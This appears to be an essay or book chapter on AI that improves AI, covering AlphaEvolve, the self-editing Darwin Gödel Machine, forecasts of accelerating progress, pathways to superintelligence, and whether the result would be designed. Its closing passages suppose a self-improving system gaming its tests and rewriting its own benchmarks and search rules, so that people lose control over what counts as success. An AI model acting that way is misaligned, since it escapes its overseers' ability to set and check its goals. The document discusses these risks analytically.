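Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts from a working program, which can be very crude, and a scoring function, both of which a person supplies. The person also marks the parts of the program that may change. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the system then repeats four steps:

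1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model with their scores and asks for an improvement.
3. It applies the model's edits and runs the new program to get a score.
4. It stores promising programs in the database, where later rounds can build on them.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and the best general one had taken 49 since Volker Strassen's work in 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres and cut the training time of the language model it uses by about 1%. That created a feedback loop, though a gain this small is far from a runaway process.

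*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's procedure as a loop that mimics natural selection, with a language model supplying the mutations. The model has been trained on an enormous amount of code and is given the scores of earlier attempts, so its mutations are educated guesses rather than random changes. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of attempts, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models and less information in its prompts, needed millions. AlphaEvolve also works better with a better language model, so progress in AI makes the search for further progress more efficient.

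The second system edits itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

The researchers began with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The agent read the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The modified agent then took a set of programming tests. It joined the archive if it still ran and could edit code, even if its score was poor, because a weak agent might lead to better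 ones.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long documents, and a procedure for reviewing their own work. Two other versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements did not help produce later ones. In the other, each round built only on the latest agent, without an archive.

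The search ran for only eighty rounds, whereas earlier evolutionary experiments tried millions of candidates, which again shows how much knowledge the language model brought to it. Anthropic had already trained that model, and it never changed during the search because training a new one would have been too expensive. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so the system improved only the tools around the model.

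Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descent, which addresses the problem that an agent with good descendants may not do well on tests itself.

### When AI does the research

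AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much it has sped up Anthropic's research. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun. They describe AI helping researchers write code and plan experiments, as well as more specific uses such as searching for network structures, tuning training settings and designing chips.

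A forecast that ignores this feedback could greatly underestimate the speed of progress, but including it makes the range of possible forecasts much wider. Suppose AI's ability doubles in the first year and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into five. If each doubling instead took 20% longer, because the easy discoveries had already been made, ten would take 26 years. Genewein and colleagues note that there is no historical precedent to fit such a model to. They expect limits of some kind to slow progress eventually, but nobody knows when.

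A digital researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for its experiments to run and for factories to make better chips. By Tadepalli's formula, multiplying research labour by a hundred with no extra computation would make progress only about 13 times faster.

Evaluation may be the most serious limit. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the answers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on programming tests. Nobody has a fast, reliable score for general intelligence, least of all for abilities beyond human level. Without one, a system that improves itself might stall, or get better at its tests and worse at everything else. Ashby's condition that selection needs a good test applies whether people or machines do the selecting.

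*From AGI to ASI* describes four pathways from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The four could all happen at once. The first is continued scaling, which forecasters can track through effective compute. The second is a change of paradigm, such as a completely new kind of network or training method, and the paper calls this nearly impossible to predict. The third is a large group of AI systems working together, and the fourth is AI that improves AI.

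The group pathway offers a more plausible form of unintended emergence. Companies might organise thousands of AI agents on purpose, but such groups might also form through markets, as agents buy services from one another. Markets favour groups that solve problems better, because they earn more, whereas nobody had a reason to favour an Internet that could reason as a whole. Superintelligence could then appear in a system that nobody had planned, and researchers could not say when, because they understand emergence in such systems poorly. But the agents would already be generally intelligent, so this could not be how machines first became generally intelligent.

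### Whether anyone would have designed it

If an AI system designs a more capable one that no person understands, it is unclear whether the result counts as deliberate, because the answer depends on what "accident" means. People would have aimed at general intelligence and chosen to use AI to get it. They would not have specified the mechanism or known why it worked, but that is largely true of the models they train now.

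People also do more in these searches than the word "automatic" suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve on scientific problems. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions. LeCun expects a similar division of work to last a long time. He compares the scientist to a PhD adviser, who can direct students smarter than he is because he chooses what they work on.

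The designer could now be a machine that has reasons for its changes. Random mutations happen for no reason, and gradient descent follows a slope without using any description of what the network is for. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine diagnoses a fault, describes a proposed addition, and writes code that a programmer can read. In that respect, its work is closer to ordinary engineering than training is. But it still keeps changes because they pass tests, as the Wrights did, and not because it has a theory of intelligence.

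A more capable system might find such a theory and use it to design its successor. General intelligence would then have come by design, but only after people had built a capable designer without the theory. If the system could explain the theory to people, they would understand intelligence too, and might get the transparent machines that Salamon and colleagues hoped for. Otherwise, people would be using a successor that only the system understood.

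In all these cases people still decide what counts as success, but they would lose that control if they let the system choose its own tests. Zhang and colleagues used benchmarks that people had supplied, and they left for future work the step of letting their machine change its own rules of search. A system that rewrote both its benchmarks and its search rules could end up with abilities and aims that no person had asked for. That would be closer to an accident than anything developers have done so far, even though they built the first machine in the series on purpose.
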